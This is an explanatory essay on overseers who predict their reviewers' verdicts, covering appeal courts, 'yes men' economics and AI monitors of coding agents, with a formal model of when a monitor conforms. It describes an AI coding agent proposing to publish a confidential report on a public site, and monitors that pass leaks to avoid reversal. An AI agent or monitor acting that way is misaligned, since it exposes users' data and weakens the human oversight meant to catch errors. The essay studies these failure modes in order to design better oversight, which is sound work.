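# When overseers can predict how their reviewers will judge them

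## Overseers, reviewers and forecasts of the reviewer's verdict

In many settings, one person or system makes a decision and a higher one can overturn it. Trial judges work under appeal courts, sports officials under video review, junior auditors under the partner who signs off the accounts, and AI systems that watch other AI systems under human staff. The hope is that two judgments catch more mistakes than one, but this becomes less likely if the first judge can predict the second's verdict and starts ruling to match it.

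Suppose an AI coding agent has to save a report to a company's internal drive. The upload fails, and the agent proposes publishing the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A separate AI monitor must pass or flag the proposal, and a human engineer may then review the monitor's decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, describes a similar case in which the monitor blocked the upload and asked the user what to do next. Now suppose a tool gives the monitor a forecast, before it decides, that the human is 92% likely to pass the proposal.

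The monitor here is the *overseer*, the person or AI system that first judges a piece of work or conduct. The engineer is the *reviewer*, the higher person, body or AI system that can uphold or overturn that judgment, and a decision that overturns it is a *reversal*. The 92% line is a *verdict forecast*, a prediction of how the reviewer would rule on the case, which the overseer gets before it decides. An overseer keeps its *independent judgment* if its decision still depends on its own evidence after it sees the forecast. *Anticipatory conformity* is ruling as one expects the reviewer to rule, against one's own reading of the evidence, to avoid a reversal. For example, the monitor might think the upload is a leak but pass it anyway because the engineer would probably overturn a flag.

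OpenAI, for example, already runs a two-layer system of this kind at scale for the coding agents its own staff use. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by one of its researchers, an AI monitor reads 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and the more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. A monitor that has learned from a log of past human verdicts may well forecast the reviewers' verdicts internally, without a separate tool.

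An overseer that follows an accurate forecast of the engineer's verdict can repeat the engineer's mistakes. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the company's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. An accurate forecaster would have given each dangerous command about an 86% chance of being approved by the tester, and a monitor that followed those forecasts would have allowed nearly all of them. Whenever the tester also approved, the overseer and reviewer would have made a *joint error*, in which both are wrong and their agreement hides the mistake.

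That gap may be a different size for engineers guarding their own systems. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and the study supported a product launch. People also check some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code's users, for example, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

### How an appeal works

Much of the evidence on two-layer judgment comes from courts. In the American federal system, a district judge rules first, and usually only the losing party can start a review, by filing a notice of appeal. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, a panel of three judges then works from the trial record, without hearing witnesses or taking new evidence. The party that appealed has to show a legal error that affected the outcome. Some rulings cannot be reviewed. For instance, the government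 cannot appeal a not-guilty verdict, so an appeal can correct a wrongful conviction but not a wrongful acquittal.

The *review rate*, the share of the overseer's judgments that the reviewer examines, therefore depends heavily on the losers, who do not appeal every defeat. Boyd and Spriggs (2009), in *An Examination of Strategic Anticipation of Appellate Court Preferences*, describe the choice as a matter of strategy, cost and anticipation, which means that litigants are forecasting the reviewer too. Their choices can direct the reviewer's time to the overseer's mistakes, because litigants often know the facts better than any judge does. Kastellec (2017), in *The Judicial Hierarchy*, sets out models in which, under the right conditions, only the losers who should have won appeal. When an AI monitor wrongly passes an action, there may be no losing party who knows that anything went wrong and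 could appeal.

Review becomes rare higher in the hierarchy. The federal courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year, but the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100.

How much a higher court defers matters as much as how often it reviews decisions. Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) ranks the standards from least to most deferential. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, without deference. They overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if the findings are "clearly erroneous", and they defer even more to decisions that the law leaves to the judge's discretion. The scale ends with decisions that no court reviews, such as a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

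An overseer can predict what the reviewer would have decided in the overseer's place, or whether the reviewer will overturn the overseer's decision. These predictions can differ when the reviewer defers to the overseer. On a question of law, they are nearly the same. On a question of fact, an appeal court may uphold a finding that its judges would not have made themselves, so a trial judge who expects them to disagree can still expect the finding to stand.

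### Four reasons to agree with a reviewer

Overseers mostly agree with their reviewers. Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, took 450 search-and-seizure cases that the federal courts of appeals decided between 1961 and 1990. For each they estimated, from the facts of the search and the year, how the Supreme Court would have ruled. The appeals court's actual decision matched the estimate in 354 cases, or 78.7%. There are at least four ways to get a number like that:

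1. Both courts read the same evidence under the same rules, and reach the same answer.
2. The lower court has learned from the higher court's earlier decisions.
3. The lower court thinks the higher court is the better judge, and defers to it.
4. The lower court fears reversal.

Only fear of reversal produces anticipatory conformity.

Shared evidence and rules are probably a large part of the explanation. Kastellec quotes Judge Jerome Frank's remark that precedent has "no bite" when a court merely follows a ruling it already thinks correct. Scholars who emphasize this explanation treat the judiciary as a team whose members all want the right outcome and whose errors are honest mistakes. The rival "agency" approach assumes that judges want different things, so a lower court deviates deliberately and the threat of reversal restrains it.

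In *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, Chen, Frankenreiter and Yeh (2023) examined lower-court cases that were already pending when a higher court ruled on a related matter. Judges who decided after the ruling were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to go the higher court's way, while reversals by the higher court had no significant effect. Judges may have followed the ruling because it changed the law or because it made a contrary decision riskier. The lack of a significant effect from reversals suggests that they were following the law.

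Deferring to a higher court can be sensible, because that court has more time and resources for each question. Klein and Hume cite the argument that a lower judge who cares only about correct answers will often do well to follow it. Sometimes the law requires a judge to follow a forecast. When a federal court has to apply a state's law and that law is unclear, its judges should predict what the state's highest court would do, which lawyers call an "Erie guess". Clerkin (2021) collects cases in which federal judges made such predictions even against a state precedent that seemed to be on point. These predictions have little to do with fear of reversal, since the state court would not hear the appeal.

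Whether lower courts should treat the courts above them this way is disputed. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, recounts that during argument in *Hughes v. United States*, Chief Justice Roberts forcefully made the case for a "predictive model" of precedent, in which lower courts try to predict what the court above will do. The blog also reports the usual objection, that a lower court's duty is to apply the law as it stands. The disagreement depends on what makes a ruling correct. If the correct ruling is the one the higher court would give, a lower court that follows an accurate forecast will rule correctly. That position looks hopeless in the monitor's case, because whether the upload leaks a confidential report does not depend on whether the engineer would approve it.

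The remaining explanation is fear of reversal, for which Klein and Hume list the usual reasons: a reversal can hurt a judge's standing with colleagues and lawyers, reduce the chance of promotion, and turn a doctrine the judge dislikes into binding law. *Reversal aversion* is an overseer's dislike of being overturned, apart from any concern about being wrong. An overseer can have it without disagreeing with the reviewer. *Reviewing Fast or Slow* (2025) formally models a higher court that can reverse quickly, without full argument, and is unsure what the lower court wants. A lower court that shares the higher court's aims may then "pander", ruling the opposite way from how it otherwise would. So evidence that two layers of oversight want the same thing does not rule out anticipatory conformity.

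Four judges, each with a different one of these motives, could all have a record of 78.7%. The agreement rate cannot tell them apart.

### Leanings, rules and forecasts for a single case

Overseers also differ in what they know beforehand. An overseer may know the reviewer's general leanings, for example that an engineer approves almost everything or that a court has grown more conservative. It may know the exact rule the reviewer applies, such as a company policy that secrets never leave the internal network. Or it may have a forecast of the reviewer's verdict in the specific case.

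A forecast can be accurate without drawing on any knowledge of the case. By the official U.S. Courts count, which treats a decision reversed only in part as affirmed, the federal courts of appeals reversed in 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits in the year to 30 September 2025. Someone who predicts "they won't reverse" every time, without reading any of the files, will be right about 92% of the time. The monitor's 92% might likewise be the engineer's overall approval rate applied to every action, in which case it reflects only a leaning. It is a case forecast only if it changes with the details of the action.

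A higher court's preferences and precedents usually agree, because what a court has done before is the best guide to what it will do next. They diverge when the court is about to abandon its own precedent, so Boyd and Spriggs treat compliance with precedent and "rational anticipation" of the higher court's preferences as separate subjects. Occasionally the reviewer itself indicates how it will rule. *The Foreshadow Docket* opens with an imagined example in which a lower court issues an order based on solid precedent and the Supreme Court suspends it, hinting in a short explanation that the law may soon change. Every other judge with a similar case then has a forecast from the Court itself.

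The evidence on overseers covers these kinds of knowledge unevenly. Studies of how American judges respond to the risk of reversal mostly concern knowledge of the higher court's leanings. Sports officials under video review know the exact rule the reviewer will apply, since the ball was either in or out, and are unsure only of what the replay will show. Chinese trial judges who ask the appeal court about a pending case get something close to the verdict itself. In experiments on auditors and other people who know their reviewer's view, that knowledge ranges from a general leaning to a stated preference on the exact question. AI judges trained on a reviewer's past verdicts learn the reviewer's leanings and perhaps the rule, while others are given the verdict on the case itself in their prompt. Results about one kind of knowledge should be applied to another only with care, because a judge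 who knows the answer may feel there is nothing left to find out, while one who knows only the higher court's politics still has a lot to find out about the case.

### Friedrich's rule, and a test

The idea that power works through expectation is much older than AI monitoring. The Harvard political scientist Carl Friedrich (1937) called it the "rule of anticipated reactions" in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, and later gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government*. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked privately how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced a change of course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked the influence of anticipation. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to possible moves,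 and by guessing correctly they avoided having to back down. Friedrich concluded that a person or group that has forced even one reversal probably influences all the decisions around it.

Friedrich's other example shows how anticipating a verdict can lead to a bad decision. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to say whether Britain would fight because he expected the Liberal public to bring the cabinet down. Friedrich reports that people who had considered the matter came to think both that the hesitation was a grave error and that Grey's prediction was right.

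The rule is a good warning about low reversal rates. A rate of 7.9% could mean that judges decide carefully or that they carefully predict how their reviewers will rule. But the rule provides no way to tell which. Without some variation to compare, influence that leaves no trace looks the same as no influence.

Let *f* be the forecast of the reviewer's verdict, *e* the evidence the overseer itself has seen, and *J* the overseer's judgment. The overseer is independent if the probability of a flag, P(*J* = flag | *f*, *e*), changes when *e* changes and *f* stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks 1,000 proposed uploads, all with the forecast "pass, 92%". It can see that 100 of the files contain passwords and that the other 900 are harmless. If it flags 90 of the 100 and 10 of the 900, it is independent. If it passes all 1,000, it is not, even though it would agree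 with the reviewing engineer on about 920 of them.

The test is fair only if *e* includes something the forecast leaves out. If the forecast already accounts for the file and its passwords, even an honest monitor may have little to add. An overseer that defers completely to a better judge also fails the test, though it may be right to defer, depending on how good the forecast and the reviewer are. Isolating anticipatory conformity requires holding the forecast and the evidence fixed while varying the penalty for reversal or the chance of review. Unlike an overseer that trusts the reviewer's judgment, one that fears reversal has a reason to rule differently when nobody will check. Klein and Hume reasoned similarly that if fear of reversal makes federal judges comply with the Supreme Court, they should side with it most often in the cases it is most likely to review.

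## When an overseer should follow the forecast, and when it will

An overseer may follow a forecast because the reviewer is probably right, or because being reversed would be bad for the overseer. A model with only two possible answers is enough to distinguish these motives. Suppose half of the proposed uploads that the monitor must pass or flag are leaks and the other half are harmless.

The monitor's own evidence points to the right answer with probability *p*, and the engineer who reviews it reaches the right verdict with probability *q*. Both probabilities are above one half, and each is the same for leaks and harmless files. Their mistakes are independent, so the engineer is no more likely to misjudge a file when the monitor's evidence is wrong about it. The forecast matches the engineer's verdict with probability *f* (which earlier stood for the forecast itself), and its errors are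 random. The engineer reviews a share *r* of the monitor's decisions, judges each case afresh, and reverses any decision that differs from that judgment.

The monitor gains *A* from a right judgment and loses *R* from a reversal. This can apply to an AI system even if it has no feelings. If its training rewarded correct judgments and penalized reversals, *A* and *R* describe the trade-off it learned.

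### Before the forecast arrives

Without a forecast, the monitor can only guess the engineer's verdict from the file. The engineer will agree with the monitor's evidence when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*m* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.7, *m* is 0.56 + 0.06, or 62%. A ruling that follows the evidence therefore matches the engineer's 62% of the time, while a ruling against it matches only 38% of the time. Following the evidence is the monitor's best way both to be right and to avoid a reversal, so a monitor that tried only to avoid reversals would behave exactly like an honest one. This is true whenever *p* and *q* are both above one half, because *m* − ½ = 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½) is then positive.

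It does require a reviewer who does better than chance on both safe and dangerous cases. The testers in Anthropic's coding study failed this requirement because they approved most of the dangerous commands. A monitor that accounted for this tendency and gave enough weight to avoiding reversals would approve every command, however obvious the danger, without forecasting the reviewer's decision in each case.

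### What the forecast has to beat

Suppose the monitor's evidence points to a leak and the forecast is "pass". One of the two must match the engineer's verdict, since there are only two answers. The odds that it is the forecast are *f*(1 − *m*) to *m*(1 − *f*), so the forecast is the better bet only if *f* is greater than *m*:

*f* > *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The forecast has to predict the engineer's judgment better than the monitor's own reading of the file does. With the numbers above, that means it must be more than 62% accurate. A forecast with 60% accuracy would not change even the most timid overseer's decision. The threshold rises as the monitor and the engineer become more accurate. If both are right 95% of the time, a forecast has to be more than 90.5% accurate before a fearful overseer would decide differently from an honest one.

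### A reviewer who is the weaker judge

Now make the forecast perfect, with *f* = 1, and keep *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.7. Out of 1,000 uploads:

| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's evidence right | 560 | 240 |
| Monitor's evidence wrong | 140 | 60 |

The forecast conflicts with the monitor's evidence in 380 cases (38%), and the monitor is right in 240 of those (63%). If accuracy is the only goal, the monitor should therefore ignore the forecast.

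Fear can change its decision. In a conflict, the monitor has a 63% chance of being right if it sticks to its evidence and a 37% chance if it follows the forecast, so conforming costs it about 0.26*A*. Sticking to the evidence brings a certain reversal if the engineer looks, which costs *rR* on average. The monitor conforms if

*rR*/*A* > (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*) = 0.10/0.38 ≈ 0.26.

If the engineer reviews everything, the overseer will follow the forecast when its dislike of reversal, *R*, is more than about a quarter of the value it places on being right, *A*. If the engineer reviews a tenth of the decisions, *R* has to be more than 2.6 times *A*. The Supreme Court hears fewer than one case for every 500 that the federal courts of appeals handle. If it picked its cases at random, an appeals judge with these values of *p* and *q* would follow the forecast only if they disliked reversal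 more than 130 times as much as they valued being right.

The Court doesn't pick cases at random, so some judges face a much higher *r* than others. The arithmetic still helps with a dispute that Klein and Hume describe. The political scientist Charles Cameron held that the prospect of Supreme Court review, though remote, is enough to motivate most judges, while Sara Benesh thought it too remote to produce much compliance. In this model, Cameron is right only if most judges hate reversal intensely, care little about which answer is right, or think their own reading is barely better than the Court's.

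A less accurate forecast takes more fear to have the same effect. The chance that the forecast points to the right answer is *s* = *fq* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*), and the monitor conforms if *rR*/*A* is above (*p* − *s*)/(*f* − *m*). For *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7:

| Accuracy of the forecast | *rR*/*A* needed for conformity |
|---|---|
| 62% or less | it never conforms |
| 70% | 2.75 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
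| 100% | 0.26 |

An overseer that follows its own evidence when the forecast is right 80% of the time may follow the forecast instead once it is always right, even if the overseer's motives and the review rate stay the same. Someone who only improves the forecasting tool can therefore unintentionally make overseers conform.

Evidence also varies from file to file, and *p* can stand for the monitor's confidence in a particular case. If the monitor finds a password in plain text and is 95% sure of a leak, the threshold under a perfect forecast rises to 0.78. If it is only 72% sure, the threshold falls to 0.05. An overseer therefore starts conforming in doubtful cases first, and it could pass a test containing only obvious violations while still copying the reviewer on everything else.

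All this assumes that the monitor values making the right judgment itself. If it instead cares about what finally happens to the file, its judgment matters only in unreviewed cases, because the engineer's verdict stands in the rest. It then conforms if *rR* exceeds 0.26(1 − *r*)*A*. At a review rate of 90%, *R* needs to be only about 3% of *A*. Very heavy review therefore gives such an overseer almost no reason to disagree, even though it sounds like the safest arrangement.

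### What conformity costs

When the monitor conforms fully to a perfect forecast, its accuracy falls from 80% to 70% because it now makes exactly the engineer's mistakes. Joint error rises from 6% to 30% because the monitor now gets wrong the 240 uploads that only the engineer would have got wrong, as well as the 60 that both got wrong anyway. The reversal rate on reviewed cases drops from 38% to zero, so a manager who judged the monitor by its reversals would think it had improved greatly.

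The final decisions on reviewed cases are no worse than before, because the engineer always made them. Accuracy on unreviewed cases falls from 80% to 70%. But I think the larger loss is that other people can learn less from agreement and disagreement.

While the monitor is independent, the two agree on 620 uploads and are right about 560 of them, or 90%. They disagree on the other 380, so a third person knows to check those. If that person always found the truth, 94% of all the uploads would end with the right decision. Once the monitor conforms, the two always agree, which leaves the third person no disagreements to check, and they are right only 70% of the time.

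The same calculation gives a worse result for Anthropic's coding study. About 9.5% of the dangerous commands would get past both the monitor and the testers if their mistakes were independent, compared with 86.4% if the monitor copied the testers.

### A reviewer who is the better judge

Suppose *p* is 0.7, *q* is 0.9, and the forecast is still perfect. The monitor's evidence and the forecast now conflict in 34% of cases, and the monitor's evidence is right in only about a fifth of those. The monitor should therefore follow the forecast even if reversals carry no penalty. Doing so raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%.

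The forecast must be more than 75% accurate to be a better guide to the file than the monitor's own evidence. It predicts the engineer's judgment better than that evidence does once it reaches 66% accuracy. Between 66% and 75%, an honest monitor relies on its own evidence, even though the engineer is a much better judge, while a sufficiently fearful monitor follows the forecast.

Even when the monitor is right to defer in each case, the system can lose a second opinion it could have used. Joint error rises from 3% to 10%, so a third person who could settle every disagreement would now get at most 90% of the uploads right, down from 97%.

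### When both make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is generous, because two judges may have studied the same textbooks or read the same misleading file, and two AI models may share much of their training data. If *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7 as before, but both are wrong in 12% of cases instead of 6%, the monitor and reviewer conflict in 26% of cases, and the monitor is right in 69% of those. A forecast must then be more than 74% accurate to matter. With a perfect forecast, the monitor conforms only if *rR*/*A* is above 0.38.

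So shared mistakes make conformity both less likely and less harmful, since joint error now rises from 12% to 30%. But part of the harm exists even without conformity. Even when the engineer and an independent monitor agree, they are right only 84% of the time. In the extreme case, the engineer shares all the monitor's mistakes and adds some more. The two then agree 90% of the time without any conformity, and the monitor is right whenever they differ.

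If the reviewer is the better judge, shared mistakes strengthen the case for deferring. With *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.9, a monitor that makes every mistake the engineer makes is never right when the two disagree.

### The case for ruling as the higher court would

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a lower court should follow a forecast of how the higher court would rule. Evan Caminker's *Precedent and Prediction* (1994) examines the idea that a lower court should act as a proxy for the court above it, giving the parties the decision they would get if the higher court had time to hear everyone. In the two-outcome model, that sets *q* to 1. A judge acting from fear and a judge acting from honesty should then again both follow any forecast that is more accurate than their own reading.

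One can reject that definition and still think the higher court usually knows better. In Lewis Kornhauser's 1995 team model, which Kastellec summarizes, a hierarchy lets some judges specialize in trials and others in appeals, and it spares trial judges from searching one another's decisions for guidance. It also puts more of the system's time into the appeals that set rules for everybody. Appeal judges should therefore reach better answers, and lower courts should follow them strictly. In terms of the two-outcome model, the judiciary has deliberately made *q* larger than *p*.

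Another reason to follow the forecast is consistency. Two courts that are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will give the same answer to the same question only 68% of the time. If both follow the same forecast, they always agree. People who have to sign contracts or plan a business might reasonably prefer a predictable court that is right 70% of the time to an unpredictable one that is right 80%. This argument is much weaker for the uploads, because nobody benefits from treating every leak alike if that means letting them all through.

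Following the forecast can also prevent appeals. The Volokh Conspiracy's *(When) Should Lower Courts Try to Predict Supreme Court Rulings?* suggests that a judge might have two duties, to get the law right and to avoid wasting the parties' time and money on a decision that will probably be reversed. Prediction would limit independent judgment without replacing it, and the judge would rely on legal principle where the forecast was unclear. The argument is strongest when the higher court reviews every case, because a lower court that departs from the forecast then only delays the final verdict, unless its reasons change the higher court's mind. As the review rate falls, a lower court that follows the forecast will have more of its mistakes become final.

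Predicting the higher court has sometimes worked out well. *Predicting, Up and Down*, which reports a survey of nearly 200 sitting American judges, calls forecasts of what a later legal decision-maker will do "predicting up" and gives the *Barnette* flag-salute case as an example. In 1940 the Supreme Court had allowed schools to expel children who refused to salute the flag. By 1942 four justices had publicly called that ruling unsound, and a federal court in West Virginia declined to follow it. The Supreme Court agreed the next year. This was not anticipatory conformity, because the West Virginia judges also believed that the compulsory salute violated religious freedom, and the forecast supported their own reading against the 1940 precedent.

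### What the team model says about forecasts

Kornhauser's argument supports following the higher court's rulings more strongly than it supports following forecasts of them. A ruling reflects work the court has already done, while a forecast built from old decisions cannot include what the court would learn by working through a new question. In the same model, trial judges should not follow one another, partly because their independent decisions help the appeal judges who later have to set a precedent.

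Bruhl (2014) assesses reasons the Supreme Court might have to defer to lower courts, including the value of independent decisions. Suppose three lower courts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three instead copy a perfect forecast of a higher court that is right 70% of the time, their unanimous answer is right 70% of the time. The higher court might take their agreement as strong support for its view, even though they only copied that view.

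A lower court can have a good reason to rule against its own beliefs even without a forecast. Cameron and Kornhauser, in *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, consider cases in which one side knows more than the judges. They find arrangements with no final errors, in which a lower court that has learned nothing useful rules against the better-informed side. For example, a company may know whether it caused a spill. If the court rules against it, an innocent company has a reason to pay for an appeal, while a guilty one may not appeal. This result assumes that judges don't mind reversals. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, drops that assumption in a model where appeals can distort an unbiased judge's rulings.

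### The Supreme Court's rule against anticipating it

The Supreme Court has told lower courts not to do what the West Virginia court did. In *Rodriguez de Quijas* (1989), it held that a lower court must follow a precedent that directly controls the case, even if later decisions have undermined the precedent's reasoning, and leave to the Supreme Court "the prerogative of overruling its own decisions."

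The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the rule in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997). A 1985 ruling had barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools for remedial lessons, and the city wanted the bar lifted. Later decisions suggested that the Court would overrule the 1985 ruling, but the lower courts followed it. The Supreme Court then overruled it and reversed the lower courts, but agreed that they had been right to follow it. In a passage that Election Law Blog quotes, the Court explains that it can still review the old principle even though the lower courts followed it.

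The lower courts in *Agostini* thus did their job correctly and were reversed for it. A judge who treats reversals as a measure of error would have to count this as a failure. But a reversal is probably not very embarrassing when the higher court says the judge was right, so the rule may reduce *R* in the cases where it requires the most independence from the forecast.

The rule bans only some uses of prediction. The Volokh Conspiracy distinguishes open defiance of a controlling precedent, which the Supreme Court has rejected, from three other practices. A lower court might read precedents differently after a change of justices, follow the general drift of an area of law, or ignore the Supreme Court's precedents where the Court has no power to review its decisions. One would expect the last practice from judges who obey only because of *r*.

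Some tasks require a forecast anyway. *The Foreshadow Docket* argues that lower courts need not anticipate a change in the law in a final decision, but that ruling on a temporary stay or injunction seems to require predicting one. Clerkin collects Erie guesses, in which federal courts predict how a state's highest court would rule, that went against state precedent. This is close to the opposite of the rule for federal law.

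Michael Dorf's *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995) raises the deeper objection that the law should not depend on which individuals hold office. A forecast can be accurate because it uses facts about those individuals. Suppose the engineer passes everything on Friday afternoons. A tool that uses this pattern will predict Friday's verdicts very well, but its predictions give the monitor no reason to think Friday's uploads are safe. The highest court also can't settle a case by predicting its own decision, so somebody has to judge the case on its merits.

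A lower court that departs from the higher court may be neither mistaken nor disobedient. In *Lower Court Discretion*, Kim objects to the view that lower courts are shirking when they use discretion, since applying law to particular cases inevitably involves some. Where the law permits more than one answer, *p* and *q* have no clear meaning.

The proxy view seems most convincing for open questions of law, where uniformity is valuable and the higher court will settle the answer anyway. It is much less convincing for questions of fact, such as whether a witness lied, because the truth doesn't depend on the higher court's ruling and the trial judge, unlike the higher court, saw the witness testify.

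### Paying for agreement

So far *R* has been taken as given. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how an employer can create something like it while trying to get honest work. The employer wants workers to put in effort but has no objective measure of the result, so it relies on a supervisor's opinion. This gives workers a reason to conform to that opinion.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss who needs to estimate some number has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages real work as long as the employee doesn't know that estimate, because the truth is the best available clue to it. But if the employee has worked out that a new plant will cost $100 million and hears that the boss expects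 $60 million, answering $60 million earns the largest reward.

In the two-outcome model, a forecast can remove an overseer's reason to look at the evidence as well as the reason to report it. Suppose an overseer earns $100 each time the reviewer agrees, the reviewer examines every case, and *p* and *q* are again 0.8 and 0.7. An overseer who guesses without opening the file will match the reviewer half the time. Opening it raises the rate to 62%, so the work is worth $12 a case. If the overseer also has a forecast with 80% accuracy, copying it earns $80 a case on average. Opening the file then adds nothing, because the overseer would follow the forecast whatever the file contained.

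Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to avoid incentive pay so that their workers stay honest, and that the pressure to conform tends to centralize decisions. That makes sense, because a boss whose workers only repeat the boss's opinion gains little by delegating.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that optimally designed contracts can avoid this trade-off between effort and honesty. A simple scheme does so in the two-outcome model. Suppose the 80% forecast is "pass", and the employer pays $100 for a pass that the reviewer upholds but $400 for an upheld flag. If the file looks like a leak, a flag has a 29% chance of being upheld and earns $116 on average, against $71 for a pass. If the file looks harmless, a flag earns only $53 on average and a pass earns $87. The honest report earns more in both cases, and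 opening the file raises the overseer's expected pay by about $19.

The scheme depends on an employer who knows the forecast and can set the bonus accurately. If the forecast is perfect, no bonus can help, because a flag against it never survives review. Redesigning a contract also can't change much of what judges fear from a reversal, such as the opinion of their colleagues.

Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, apply the idea to a case much like that of an overseer and a reviewer. Supervisors rate workers and may favour the ones they like, so a firm might want to check the ratings directly. Prendergast and Topel warn that such monitoring can create yes men, and argue that firms may do better with bureaucratic rules for rewards and with pay that depends less on the ratings.

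Concern for reputation can also lead people to disagree. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that a person may follow an instruction because it contains information, but may also defy it to look talented if nobody else knows how good that person's own information is. So an overseer that often contradicts the forecast isn't necessarily independent. To be independent, it would have to contradict the forecast when its evidence does.

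A boss who wants honest work should hide any opinion until the work is done. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses with yes men tend to do the opposite, and suggests this is because they have bosses too, who may think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree. A reviewer whose superiors dislike reversals would have a similar reason to let the overseer know the verdict in advance.

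## How accurately a reviewer's verdict can be forecast

A forecast gives an overseer reason to change its mind only if it predicts the reviewer's verdict better than the overseer's own reading does. Most published forecasts of appeals probably don't, even though some score above 80%.

### Guessing the usual outcome

The easiest way to get a high score is to always predict the most common outcome. For American appeals, that means guessing "affirmed" every time, since the reversal rate in the federal courts is low. The share of cases with a given outcome is that outcome's *base rate*.

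A judge who knows only that appeals courts affirm most rulings would predict "affirmed" whether she ruled for the landlord or the tenant, so the prediction can't help her decide between them. Likewise, Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, so a tool that always predicts approval will almost always be right but will miss every rejection.

Overworked appeal judges may be relying on the base rate, in which case "affirmed" is a good forecast partly because they don't review cases closely. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, tested this with about 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeal courts, on the theory that extra judges would give courts more time to find mistakes. Each added judgeship was associated with a rise of half a percentage point in the reversal rate, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

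### Chinese civil appeals

Testing a tool on equal numbers of reversals and affirmances prevents it from scoring well just by predicting the more common outcome. In *AppealCase*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,000 Chinese civil cases, matching each trial judgment to the appeal judgment that followed. They gave 20 AI models the trial judgment and the appellant's claim, and asked for the reasons for any reversal, such as an error of fact or of law. The best model, Doubao-1.5-pro, had an F1 score of about 45%.

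F1 combines *precision* and *recall*. If a tool warns of 100 reversals and 60 of them happen, its precision is 60%. If there were 120 reversals in all, the tool caught half of them, so its recall is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. Huang and colleagues averaged F1 over the possible answers, so a score of 45% doesn't mean the model did worse than a coin toss.

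Huang and colleagues suggest that such predictions could help trial courts avoid mistakes. Trial courts would then be overseers forecasting their reviewers' verdicts. But a trial judge doesn't have the appellant's claim before ruling, and could at best give the model a draft judgment and a guess at what the loser would complain about. In 4,519 of the 10,000 cases, someone also submitted new information during the appeal, usually evidence. The researchers tested these cases separately and also gave the models the appeal court's account of the facts. With that account, which no trial judge could have had, the best F1 rose to 57%.

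Training on past verdicts seems to improve forecasts a lot. Huang and colleagues trained a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) on 80% of the data. It scored 56% on the trial court's version of the task, well above all 20 models that were only given instructions, most of which were far larger. A company with a long log of its reviewers' decisions might get much better forecasts than these 20 scores suggest.

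Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AppellateGen*, ran a simpler test on 1,000 Chinese appeals, half of them reversals. Their best system used four AI agents to identify the disputed issues, look up the law, predict the outcome and draft the judgment. It predicted 67% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone did about as well. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are much stronger, so these scores probably understate what is now possible.

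Even so, 67% accuracy is far below what a judge would need. The appeal courts reversed only 10.7% of the 7,351 cases in the full collection. Suppose a tool is right about 67% of reversals and 67% of affirmances. Out of 1,000 ordinary appeals, it would correctly warn of 72 reversals and give 295 false alarms. A judge who saw a warning would therefore face about a 20% risk of reversal instead of 11%, but would still usually be safer keeping the ruling than switching to the opposite one.

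For its warnings to be right more than half the time, the tool would have to correctly predict more than 89% of reversals and more than 89% of affirmances. This is the accuracy threshold from the two-outcome model, which is 89% here because the appeal courts agree with the trial judges in 89% of these cases.

### Brazilian judges against a model

The best test of what an overseer could know in advance comes from Brazil. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, trained models on 612,961 appeals from federal small claims courts, which mostly hear disputes over social security and other benefits. The models used only the text of the trial ruling, which a trial judge could have before issuing it. Five federal judges and 17 judicial clerks then used the same kind of text to predict the outcomes of 690 appeals.

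Appeal panels upheld the trial court in 79% of cases. Accuracy and F1 can overstate a tool's performance when one outcome is much more common, so De Menezes-Neto and Clementino used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts all four combinations of prediction and outcome. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than chance. On the 690 appeals, the best model scored 0.35 and the experts 0.13.

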